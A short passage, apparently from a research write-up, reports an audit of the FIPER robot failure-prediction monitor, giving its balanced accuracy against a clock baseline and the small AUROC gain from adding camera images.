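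The audit doesn't show that FIPER's alarms depend on elapsed time. On a measure that gives late alarms less credit, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER. But when Li and colleagues considered only runs still in progress at a quarter of the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.533 and 0.669 on the four tasks with enough data. On PushT, it was no better than chance at any of the three points they checked.

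They also measured how much camera images improve a monitor that already has the robot's state and actions. In 1,248 new runs of equal length, adding the images raised the AUROC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain.
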